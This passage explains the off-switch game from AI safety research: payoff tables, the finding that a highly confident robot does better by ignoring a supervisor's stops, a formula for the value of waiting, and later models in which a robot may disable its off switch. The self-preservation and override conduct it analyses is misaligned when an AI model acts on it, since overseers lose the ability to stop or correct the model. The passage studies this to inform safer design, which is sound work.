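| **90%** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| **98%** | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

This robot does better by ignoring the supervisor when its confidence is above about 91%, because most of her stops would then be false alarms. Training that makes a robot more competent can therefore weaken its reason to accept stops, unless the supervisor's false alarms also become rarer. But if a bad action is worth −100 instead of −1, the robot does better by waiting even at 98% confidence, since waiting is worth 0.83 and acting at once is worth −1.02.

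Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same general conclusion. A robot that is certain of U should wait only for a person who never errs. They give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

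Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(override)

The slope is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the action rises as U increases. An override is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on what is at stake. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, though, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't propose anything useful.

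Later versions of the game change how the person behaves. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, represent human error as random variation in what an otherwise rational person wants, which lets them calculate the robot's best action for any pattern of errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates her preferences and the robot then estimates U from them. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If she isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and it may disable the switch even then.

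The original game's model of human error also overstates how reliable supervisors are. It gives the probability that a person allows an action as 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β now means more mistakes, so mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Someone who allows a loss of 10 in 27% of cases would allow a loss of 100 in only about one case in 22,000. A robot that relied on this formula would have treated the silence of the drivers who crashed on the test track as near-conclusive evidence that they wanted it to continue.
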